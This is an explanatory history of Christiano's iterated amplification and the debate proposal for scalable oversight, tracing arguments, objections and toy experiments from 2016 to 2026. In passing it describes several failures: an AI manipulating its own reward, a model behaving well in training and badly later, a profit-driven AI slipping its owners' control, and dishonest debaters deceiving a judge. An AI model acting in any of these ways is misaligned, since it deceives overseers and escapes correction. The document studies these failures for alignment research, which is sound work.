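# From Christiano's benign model-free RL to iterated amplification, debate and scalable oversight

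## The prosaic AI problem and the 2017 proposal for benign reinforcement learning

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Scalable oversight, a branch of alignment, deals with supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Much of it grew out of blog posts written in 2016 and 2017 by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley. Christiano wanted to use existing training methods to build powerful AI that would not turn against its users. In March 2017 he outlined a way to do this for reinforcement learning, a common kind of training. The approach was later called iterated amplification.

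In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions. A reward function scores each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more likely. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent learns directly which action to take in each situation, without planning. A model-based agent learns to predict what will happen next and searches through possible plans before picking one.

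Christiano called an agent "benign" if it does not work against the interests of its user. A benign agent can be useless, or even do terrible damage through incompetence, as long as it is not aiming at something bad. He called the concept "extremely informal". By 2018 he mostly wrote "aligned" instead, meaning that the AI is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges still counts as aligned if the mistake was honest.

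In the early posts, Christiano also used the phrase "AI control", which he took from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He meant roughly what people now call alignment, although Bostrom's control problem also included measures such as locking an AI in a secure box.

### The case for starting with known methods

On 19 November 2016, Christiano argued that alignment research should focus on what he called prosaic AI. He meant artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can replicate human behavior and that developers build by scaling up known techniques, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this happening above 10%. His main evidence was that, over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with lots of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think.

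He expected reinforcement learning to produce a system of this kind. An entry on the website Arbital, *Problem: safe AI from episodic RL*, gives a reason to care about that case even if AGI arrives some other way. Any algorithm that performs well across many real-world environments could probably also perform well on reinforcement learning tasks, so anyone who can build powerful AI can probably build a powerful reinforcement learner.

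Nobody knew how to make such a learner pursue what people want. Christiano's example was an automated company trained by reinforcement learning to maximize profit. At first it makes cheaper widgets and its shareholders get rich. A more capable version might also influence government policy, or extort and manipulate its rivals. The shareholders keep the benefits only while they control the hardware and the reward signal, and the public is safe only while the law can restrain the company. Once the company is more powerful than its shareholders and the law, the shareholders have no ready way to make it represent their interests, because they trained it only on a number that was easy to calculate.

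Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later objected in the comments that a trained agent does not necessarily end up wanting reward, so well-chosen rewards might produce an agent that does carry out human wishes. Christiano agreed that the agent might not want reward, but answered that saying rewards have unpredictable effects on an agent's thinking is very different from knowing which rewards would have the effect people want. That seems right, so his 2016 point still holds.

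Christiano thought a universal agreement to keep such systems weak might work for a while, but anyone who broke it would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors with very powerful AI could overtake the honest majority. He thought humanity could probably handle the situation, but with "a significant risk of trouble".

Christiano argued for starting immediately because prosaic AGI, by definition, involves no new ideas. Having the system in front of them might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but it would not take them from having no idea how to proceed to having one. He also put a limit on how much efficiency researchers could lose by starting early. Suppose the right alignment method depends on an unknown design detail, and the most likely option has a 25% chance of being correct. Knowing the answer in advance would make a researcher at most four times as efficient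 as betting on that option. And if alignment turned out to be easy, researchers ought to be able to solve it now and move on.

Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thought the project was probably infeasible. They believed that building an AI whose behavior people can explain would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Without that explanation, they saw little reason to believe that any AI was aligned.

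Christiano replied that a claim of impossibility has to cover every solution anyone might think of, and that no argument he had seen came close. He also thought that a real proof of infeasibility would be very valuable, because it would show that the world could not catch up on alignment after building AGI and would give AI developers a strong reason to coordinate. He held the same view in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, where he described MIRI as treating the difficulty as already known. He was not yet convinced himself, so he was not surprised that MIRI had trouble convincing others.

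Views within MIRI also differed. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda by four MIRI researchers including co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, surveyed eight areas of alignment work on learning systems. One of its open questions was how to train reinforcement learners to act in ways that an intelligent overseer can meaningfully assess, which is very close to Christiano's problem. A MIRI talk from the same year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, started from the premise that future AGI may share many qualities with present-day machine learning.

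### Three research areas and three requirements

Christiano published the first version of his scheme in 2016 under the name ALBA. His code repository *alba* contains a program that runs the scheme with mocked-up AI capabilities, to show exactly how the proposed system would work. He warns there that the system is theoretical for now and has "deal-breaking problems". Christiano (2017) was about as candid in his January slides, *Scalable AI control*, where he named the program's main function "hopefully_aligned_agent".

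On 6 February 2017 Christiano sorted the missing pieces into three research areas. Robustness means that an agent stays benign on inputs unlike those in its training, where ordinary machine learning systems can behave arbitrarily badly. Reward learning means learning the reward function from an overseer's judgments instead of writing it by hand. The third area, which he called deliberation or amplification, deals with tasks on which the overseer's judgment is not good enough. His example was city planning. It is easy to see how to train an AI to produce plans that sound good to people, but training one to produce plans better than people can judge would apparently require spending billions of dollars to build the cities and see which ones work.

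Any solution also had to meet three requirements. It had to be secure, which for Christiano meant that it works even in the worst case and that there is an argument for why it does, not just a record of past success. It had to be competitive, costing little more than unsafe AI and performing no worse. Without this requirement, avoiding unsafe AI would be trivial, since people could use a simpler tool such as a spreadsheet. And it had to be scalable, so that it keeps working as the underlying learning algorithms become much more powerful. A handwritten reward function probably isn't scalable, since a clever enough agent will find cases where the function differs from what its author wants.

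The slides present competitiveness as a matter of incentives. Christiano wanted an "aligned analog" of each kind of AI that works, nearly as efficient as the original. If researchers can supply one, nobody has a reason to use the unsafe version. If they cannot, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, leaving a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers got.

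Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, doubted that such strict requirements were a good guide. He wrote that people might spend years looking for guaranteed robustness without achieving it or proving it impossible, while the systems they train in practice might turn out robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Christiano had conceded that his requirements might be impossible to meet, but he wanted to know exactly why before accepting weaker ones.

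### How the 2017 scheme works

Christiano's scheme of 19 March 2017 combines the three research areas in a loop. It starts with a human expert H as the overseer, and Christiano assumes that H is benign.

Reward learning turns H's judgments into a reward function, and training on that function produces an agent A, which is much faster than H but weaker. A should be able to do any task that H can do and the learning algorithm can learn. If the training is robust, A also stays benign in unfamiliar situations, although it may handle them badly.

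Repeating that step alone would produce weaker and weaker agents, each a copy of a copy, so the next step makes something stronger. H gets, say, an hour to think about a single decision and can consult A thousands of times. Christiano wrote Hᴬ for the combination of H and those copies of A. Running Hᴬ takes thousands of times as many resources as running A, which is acceptable because it is used to judge the next agent's behavior. Hᴬ must eventually reach better decisions than A without picking up new goals of its own.

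Hᴬ then takes over as overseer and trains a new agent, A⁺, which is as fast as A and more capable. H consults many copies of A⁺, and the cycle repeats:

H → A → Hᴬ → A⁺ → Hᴬ⁺ → …

The steps alternate between giving up ability for speed and giving up speed for ability. The hope is that each round gains more than it loses.

Christiano made two claims about this loop and said that he had formalized neither. One is that every agent in the sequence is benign, however long the sequence runs. The argument is by induction and starts from a benign H. If reward learning and robustness work, a benign overseer produces a benign agent. If amplification works, a benign agent produces a stronger overseer that is also benign.

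An induction like this needs each step to hold with certainty, but nothing in machine learning does. To use hypothetical figures, if each round has an independent 1% chance of producing an agent that is not benign, the chance of at least one failure over 20 rounds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The errors may also grow. If the chance of failure instead starts at 0.1% and doubles each round, it passes 50% after nine doublings.

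Such growth is plausible here because the overseer relies on so many copies. If H consults A a thousand times, and each answer has an independent 0.1% chance of being malign, the chance that at least one is malign is 63%. Christiano knew that error probabilities might increase exponentially, and suggested a stronger definition of amplification to prevent it. For instance, H could put the same question to several copies and compare the answers. But copies of one agent are likely to fail on the same inputs, so this probably provides less safety than consulting independent advisers would.

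The other claim is that the final agent performs as well as the best agent that model-free reinforcement learning can produce by any means. It needs three assumptions:

- For every level of capability short of the maximum, there is some agent below that level whose amplified version is above it.
- Amplification preserves order. If A is at least as capable as B, then Hᴬ is at least as capable as Hᴮ.
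- Reward learning produces an agent at least as capable as the lesser of two things, the overseer and the best the learning algorithm can do, even with robust training.

Suppose that the fast agents level off at some capability *s*, short of the algorithm's limit. By the first assumption, there is an agent B below *s* whose amplified version is above *s*. Since the sequence climbs toward *s*, it eventually produces an agent more capable than B. Amplification preserves order, so the overseer built from that agent is also above *s*, and reward learning then yields a fast agent above *s*. This contradicts the supposition, so the sequence cannot level off before the limit.

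That argument works if capability is a single number, but Christiano thought of it as a lattice, an ordering in which two agents can each be better at different things. In a lattice, the sequence could climb toward *s* forever without matching B at everything B can do, so the argument would need something more. Christiano himself called "capabilities" a leaky abstraction. The argument also makes a large, unsupported assumption that amplification can get past every level, which means that a person with enough weaker helpers can eventually reach any level of skill.

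### What it would cost

A safe method that costs ten times as much as an unsafe one fails the competitive requirement, so Christiano worked out what the overhead would consist of. Reward learning and robust training slow things down by some percentage. On top of that comes the overseer, whose cost is the number of overseer calls per agent call, multiplied by how much more expensive each overseer call is. He gave an example of values that he would be happy with:

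10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%

Christiano hoped that training would slow by only 10%. He also hoped that the overseer would be called once for every 10,000 agent calls, at 1,000 times the cost of an agent call, which would add another 10%. He had not measured these figures, and the total overhead is very sensitive to them. If the same overseer were called once for every 100 agent calls, a ratio he also used as an example, it would add 1,000% to the cost of running the agent.

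Training a sequence of *N* agents also takes longer than training one, by a factor of *N* if each agent takes equally long. But if each agent takes only 20% as long to train as the next, all the earlier agents together add at most 25% to the training time of the last (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …).

Christiano's other answer was to collapse the sequence into a single agent that trains continuously while helping H judge the agent's behavior. He thought this version was more practical and closer to how people do reinforcement learning. It is also more dangerous because the agent helps set its own reward. It can learn to manipulate the reward function, which can then reward further manipulation. To break this cycle, H could sometimes judge without the agent's help or consult an older version of it, but Christiano noted that both fixes reintroduce the sequence that the single agent was supposed to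 replace. A sequence also lets developers ensure that capabilities increase gradually, and he saw no straightforward way to do that with a single agent.

### Early objections and the limits Christiano set

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rejected the induction's basic premise. He argued that "aligned" has no meaning apart from how capable an agent is, so it makes no sense to speak of making an agent stronger while keeping it aligned. A reward function might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances, and each agent might pass it on faithfully to the next. If the agents grow more capable while their goals stay the same, one will eventually be powerful enough to take over and push the world into circumstances that nobody had considered, where maximizing that function is a disaster.

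Christiano answered that he meant an agent that is trying its best to do what people want, not one that is faithful to a fixed reward function. If people can see that maximizing some function is against their interests, an agent that hands that function to its successor has already failed to try. He added that one can help someone in this sense without knowing what that person really wants, even if the person is an alien. He conceded that an agent might still generalize catastrophically to situations it had never seen, and Armstrong replied that this probably summed up his whole objection.

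Christiano and Armstrong disagreed about what kind of problem this was. Christiano pointed out that an agent trained on the correct reward function could fail in the same way, so he wanted to treat the danger as a matter of robustness, separate from the choice of reward. Armstrong replied that ALBA seemed needlessly complicated if nothing was wrong with the reward function, and that a scheme like ALBA might help to fix the reward function if something was wrong with it. Christiano granted that it was reasonable to doubt whether his abstractions made sense, and that his entire approach might well break down there.

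Jessica Taylor, lead author of the 2016 MIRI agenda, raised different objections in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017). Taylor pointed out that ALBA could match only rivals whose power comes from learning, not those that rely on search or logic. Taylor also found the scheme hard to work on, because it was plausible that amplification and the other parts would work, but plausibility gave a researcher little to build a proof from. Christiano replied that learning was the dominant component of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. He was aiming for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each, and did not expect a formal proof.

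In March 2017, Christiano limited the scheme to the parts of an AI system trained with model-free reinforcement learning or similar methods, such as artificial evolution. Systems that plan extensively with a model of the world would need an aligned version of their own, and he named them as a likely sticking point. His largest technical doubt was whether training could ever be robust enough to rule out malign behavior in general, a question researchers have since tested on real models. Even so, he gave the basic strategy a chance "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually producing benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents. By then he had set aside the unfinished conceptual questions to work on a practical implementation, because he thought the ideas would benefit more from evidence about what works.

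## Iterated amplification explained and tested, 2017 to 2019

In October 2017, seven months after Christiano outlined his scheme, the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Its training loop looked a lot like the one in Christiano's scheme. He compared the two in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, posted on 19 October, and called the program a "proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy".

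### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero trains a neural network to predict, from a board position, which move the program will eventually choose and which player will win. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game and uses those predictions to decide where to look. The search finds better moves than the network would pick on its own, but it is slow, so the program trains the network to predict what the search will choose. As the network improves, so does the search, which then gives the network better moves to learn from.

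In Christiano's terms, the search amplifies the network. The other half of the loop, training a fast system to reproduce the results of a slow one, became known as distillation. Outside Go, he imagined replacing the search with something like a question-answering system that splits a question into pieces and calls itself on each piece. He wanted to drop tree search because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He hoped that letting an agent "think longer" would preserve it, as long as the agent was close enough to aligned at the start.

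The comparison fails because the rules of Go determine who won. Even if both players move at random, somebody wins every simulated game, and the result corrects the network. Someone who combines an AI's answers about city planning has no such result to check against. Christiano agreed in the comments that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the experiments that he and two colleagues published in 2018.

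Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made the same point in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. A developer could train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, run that for another 200 steps, and so on. But if the original network would stop improving at some point no matter how long it ran, this process would stop improving at the same point, because the networks never learn which moves win.

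Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time.

### Cotra's account of the loop

Christiano's blog published a step-by-step explanation of the scheme by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. On 5 March 2018, habryka recommended the post to readers of the forum LessWrong in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (2018). The Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, republished it on 29 November that year.

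Cotra began with a trade-off between capability and safety in training an AI personal assistant. Broad training rewards the assistant for the eventual consequences of its actions, or has it infer the user's deepest values from behavior. This can produce strategies that no human would think of, but the goal the assistant learns will only approximate what the user wants, and pursuing an almost correct goal to the extreme could be disastrous. Narrow training has the assistant imitate a human expert, or gives it frequent rewards for actions that look reasonable. That keeps the assistant close to known human behavior, which is safer but limits what it can do. Cotra wanted to know how narrow training could still lead to an AI much more capable than the best humans.

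Her answer was to repeat one line:

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

H and A are the human and the agent from Christiano's scheme, and the arrow means the result replaces A. In the assistant example, H first trains an agent A[0] by imitation until it can do the job nearly as well as H. This assumes much better imitation learning than anyone had in 2018. A[0] has no new skills, but it is much faster than H and can run in many copies. H can ask one copy to find a time for team meetings, another to order the client's lunch and another to balance the client's budget, then combine the results. With this help, H is a better assistant than A[0], but much slower. Distillation trains A[1] to get the same results quickly, and H then works with copies of A[1].

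Cotra gave three conditions that seemed necessary, though probably not sufficient, for this to work. Distill and Amplify must each preserve alignment, as in Christiano's induction. At least some people must also be able to reach arbitrarily high ability through repeated amplification, given enough time, memory and assistants about as intelligent as themselves.

She thought the final agent could take as little compute to run as an ordinary one, since it is just another learned model. It was less clear how much compute training it would take.

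Christiano's 2017 post had treated reward learning and robustness as separate ingredients. Cotra included both in the Distill step and used imitation as her main example. If imitation were perfect, the case for safety would be fairly simple, because a team of copies of a trustworthy person might well be trustworthy too. Suppose the first agent is useless and H always consults two copies of the latest agent. After one round, the new agent acts like one copy of H. After two rounds it acts like a team of three, and after *n* rounds like a team of 2ⁿ − 1, so ten rounds would give the equivalent of 1,023 copies of H.

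That argument does not work for an agent that learns from rewards, because the agent can look for actions that the overseer mistakenly scores highly. Christiano expected to use learned rewards in many important applications, so he needed a different argument for those.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and Dario Amodei, both then at the AI company OpenAI, announced the first test on 22 October 2018 in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, where they described the idea as in its "very early stages". Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) reported the full results in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They tested whether the loop could learn stably and efficiently without any external measure of success.

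They called the agent X. It started out answering at random and learned through four processes that ran in parallel:

1. H answers a question with X's help. H asks a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, sees X's answer to each, and then gives a final answer. The system records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
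4. X learns to give those answers directly, without any subquestions.

H′ is meant to save human labor. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, so it should need far fewer examples than X needs to learn the whole task. But X's answers change as X improves, so H′ has to keep learning.

At first, X's answers are useless, and X can only learn to answer questions that H can answer alone. Once X has learned those, H can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. X never has to split questions into smaller ones, and it may end up solving the problem in a completely different way from H.

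Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy tasks. A handwritten algorithm played the part of H.

| Task | What X has to find | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after *k* rounds of the same shuffle | Do half the rounds, then the other half, plus one more if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined by earlier variables | Find the two earlier values and look up the result | 6,000 |
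| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

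For example, in the first task, σ might be the permutation that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The question is σ⁷(1), the result of applying σ seven times starting from 1. Since 7 = 3 + 3 + 1, H can rewrite this as σ(σ³(σ³(1))). H asks X for σ³(1) and gets 5, then asks for σ³(5) and gets 3. Finally, H looks up σ(3), which is 2. X then trains on the answer 2 until it can give that answer without help, and H can start using X's answers for seventh powers to work out 14th and 15th powers. The experiments used permutations of up to 64 items and powers up to 63.

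H always got a correct answer when it looked up a single fact such as σ(3). These lookups did for X, to a limited extent, what the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. Nobody gave X the right answers to the larger questions, but all of its answers ultimately rested on true facts and a correct method for combining them, both of which a person judging a city plan may lack.

Errors can still build up, since H needs two correct answers about σ³ to get σ⁷ right. Christiano and colleagues observed a small loss of this kind, as H′ working with X was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was one level below. X learned the tasks despite these losses, which is encouraging for Christiano's 2017 induction, although the errors were wrong answers to toy problems rather than malign behavior.

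The shortest path task was less straightforward because H had no direct rule for finding the right first step. H compared X's suggestion with another candidate, either a second suggestion from X or a random neighboring point. If both were valid, H asked X which was closer to the destination and kept that one. X therefore improved partly by checking its own guesses against each other.

The researchers compared the results with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains directly on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. The comparison slightly favors amplification, since each call to H reveals part of a method already known to solve the problem. Still, the researchers achieved their aim of coming close to supervised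 learning with less information.

Amplification also used about twice as much computation per question. Producing each training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, which used roughly as much computation as training X on that answer. In a comment on *Prize for probable problems*, a contest he ran in spring 2018, Christiano had written that he wanted the overhead's share of total resources to shrink toward zero as AI became more complex. He would be pessimistic if the overhead stayed as large as the resources needed for the unaligned AI. The toy experiments had an overhead of about that size, but they were too small to show whether it would shrink.

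Christiano and colleagues acknowledged several limits of their experiments. Because an algorithm took the human's place, the experiments did not test whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. X learned only by predicting answers, not by maximizing a learned reward. The researchers chose training questions that gave X practice on the subquestions H would ask, which a developer would have to arrange separately for a real task. They tested accuracy on new questions of the same kinds, but did not test robustness by looking for strange inputs that might make X behave badly. In June 2019, researchers outlined three follow-up projects, including one on high school mathematics, but were not working on them at the time.

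Christiano and colleagues gave some reasons to expect decomposition to work outside toy problems. To compare two designs for a transit system, a person could have copies of X estimate costs, forecast ridership and look for risks, and then weigh the answers. The process can work even if it is very inefficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. The copies also have no office politics or conflicting incentives. This makes the idea plausible, but the most important question was whether such gains continue round after round, and Christiano and colleagues left a convincing demonstration to future work.

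### The 2017 post as a general outline

A week after OpenAI's announcement, Christiano began collecting his writing on the subject into a sequence on the Alignment Forum, *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018). The first part states the problem and includes the 2016 argument for prosaic AI. The third part, which he called the core of the sequence, includes the March 2017 post "Benign model-free RL". He described the post there as a general outline of iterated amplification, into which researchers could substitute any algorithms for reward learning, amplification and robustness.

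Cotra's explanation and the 2018 paper appear in the same part as variants of one idea. Imitating H's answers, as X did, is therefore one way to implement the outline. The whole approach could still work if that method failed, and the method's success on toy tasks is little evidence for the versions that rely on rewards. Christiano devoted the last two parts to the missing pieces, and wrote that the intuitions behind the scheme might matter more than the scheme itself.

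### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky wrote his critique in March 2018, before the experiments, and MIRI published it in May with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky was most interested in exact imitation. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also do something harmful, such as secretly sending out phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties.

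Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could safely build such an imitation. Copying a great Go player's style so well that a scholar can't tell the difference is harder than beating that player, and a person needs pencil and paper to imitate a pocket calculator. An AI that could imitate a human exactly would probably have to be smarter than any human, so developers would need a safe superintelligence before they could start. If the imitation only has to fool people, it could still have harmful properties that people can't detect.

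Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He wanted a smarter overseer, built by amplification, that could see enough of the weaker agent's thinking to notice harmful side effects. Developers would also search for situations where the agent was likely to behave badly. An imperfect agent might then make many mistakes without trying to cause harm. He considered both problems hard, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. His reply answers the objection about exact copying, but it depends mostly on methods that did not exist in 2018.

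Yudkowsky's deeper worry was about gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small adjustments. He compared it to natural selection, which optimized humans to spread their genes but left them with hundreds of other goals and no explicit goal of spreading genes. He expected the same from any current method powerful enough to produce general intelligence. A network trained to imitate H could learn to produce the right answers while having aims of its own.

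In the comments, Christiano gave three reasons to doubt the analogy. Evolution involved no attempt to prevent this kind of failure, whereas developers can train an AI on cases where the intended goal and other goals lead to different behavior. Developers can also use an overseer nearly as smart as the AI they are training, or smarter if amplification works. And they only need an AI that accepts correction, which he compared to breeding an animal for docility rather than to care about some precise goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could breed docile superhumans with the basic methods already available.

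These replies weaken the analogy, but they don't show that the safeguards would work against an AI that behaves well in training and badly later. In another exchange, Christiano put the chance that alignment methods would scale well with AI at better than one in three, and described Yudkowsky as more than 90% confident that they would not.

They also disagreed about amplification itself. Yudkowsky argued that a group of good people can carry out a harmful plan if each handles a small piece and nobody understands the whole. He asked how agents that live for only a day, long enough to learn algebra, could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks without running an AI that none of them understood. Christiano replied that combining aligned parts was not enough, and that amplification had to improve ability without introducing harmful optimization. He suggested settling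 the matter by experiment.

Christiano held a contest offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and a commenter called eric_langlois won $3,000 of it for a related criticism. Christiano had proposed showing each copy of the agent only a little information, so that no input could manipulate it. Langlois argued that the copies might still be able to run any computer program together, so a hostile input could make the whole system do something harmful without corrupting any single copy. Giving each copy less information could also make such an attack harder to notice. Wei Dai won the largest prize, $5,000, for points about how hard it would be to learn to accept correction in small pieces.

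Christiano thought people could probably learn to break up even a task like Yudkowsky's, and hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader checked two years later, Christiano said progress was reasonable but "much slower than I had hoped", even on questions he considered easier than Yudkowsky's.

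## Debate as a near-equivalent of amplification, 2018 to 2026

In *AI safety via debate* (May 2018), Geoffrey Irving and his OpenAI colleagues Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They found the idea while trying to understand amplification better, although their paper came out five months before the amplification experiments.

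### The debate game

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge picks whoever gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to win as often as possible. After training, users can skip the debate and take an agent's opening answer.

For example, suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge never hears a full list of the pros and cons. An agent that abandons its line, say by switching to Hawaii, loses.

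The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

### How a weak judge could settle a huge question

Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge can test whether a single number is prime, but could never count all the primes. If Bob disputes the total, Alice has to say how many primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. They repeat this with that half of the range, and keep going until only one number is left for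 the judge to test.

There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She puts four of them in 1 to 8 and three in 9 to 16. Bob picks the upper half, which really has two. Alice then puts one in 9 to 12 and two in 13 to 16, and Bob picks 13 to 16. She puts one in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16, and Bob picks the last pair. She has to say which of 15 and 16 is prime, and the judge can see that neither is. Each split halves the range, so a debate about the number of primes up to a 100-digit number takes only about 330 splits.

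Irving and colleagues generalized this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, H. On its own, H can solve only problems that have a fast solution, a class called P. If one agent proposes solutions for H to check, the pair can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as a sudoku. In a debate about a question q, Alice wins with perfect play if

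∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

This means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts her answer. With enough turns, such debates can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues called this only an analogy. Their theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. They took the theorem as a sign that a weak judge need not limit which questions an AI can learn to answer truthfully. But Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, and a real AI may be unable to work that out.

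### The first experiment

The 2018 paper reported one experiment, on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. Two players could see the whole image, and one had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Each named its digit at the start, and then they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the player arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones.

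The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and debate raised this to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to commit to a digit. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Some of the improvement must have come from the fact that the players choosing the pixels could see the image. The players also searched for good moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether agents can learn to debate. Every pixel they revealed was genuine, whereas a debater using words can make things up.

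### How debate compares with amplification

Irving and colleagues divided amplification into three roles. An answerer answers questions, a questioner splits them into subquestions, and a checker combines the results. In debate, one debater acts as the answerer and the judge acts as the checker. The opposing debater replaces the questioner and decides which part of the answer to examine. It learns by trying to win, while amplification's questioner learns by imitating a person.

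This gives debate an advantage when people would struggle to think of the right subquestion. Debate can also be shorter. If the judge can compare any two vacation spots, two statements are enough to find the best of a million, because Alice names a spot and Bob wins if he names a better one. Amplification would need something like a knockout tournament with 20 rounds. The advantage disappears if developers train the questioner to expose flaws in the answerer's answers.

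In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same problems, since PSPACE is also the class of problems that a computer can solve by splitting questions repeatedly to a moderate depth. Christiano did not count debate as a form of iterated amplification, but he later wrote that he and Irving expected either both to work or neither. If they were right, tests of debate are also evidence about the 2017 scheme. These tests are especially useful because debaters learn from rewards based on a judge's verdicts, and the 2018 amplification experiments did not test learning from rewards.

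### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something vague and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that has no access to the rest of the debate.

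They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw somewhere that neither debater can find. Suppose the question is whether an enormous number is prime. The honest debater runs a fast test that shows it isn't. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges, and almost any small range the judge examines will contain no factors.

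Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factors are hard to find. But for every physics question they were studying, they thought a dishonest debater could build an argument that looked just like an honest one. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a long chain of reasoning that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably contains a mistake somewhere.

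They concluded that debate can only verify arguments that are short enough to search for flaws, or that still hold despite a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified with such arguments, and that amplification might have the same limit. This weakens Christiano's 2017 assumption that, with enough help, an overseer can surpass any level of ability.

### New rules for debaters with limited computing power

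In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoided obfuscation by making one debater, Alice, write out every step of her argument. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest debater can win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. To supervise an AI that drafts contracts, a person might need to read only a few sentences of each one. But Alice has to spell out everything in steps a person could check, and experts often know things from experience that they could not justify this way in any reasonable time.

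In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. For a computation made of *s* simple logical operations, log₂ *s* + 3 bits is enough. With about a million operations, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the operation Bob disputes and 3 give its two inputs and the output Alice claims. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

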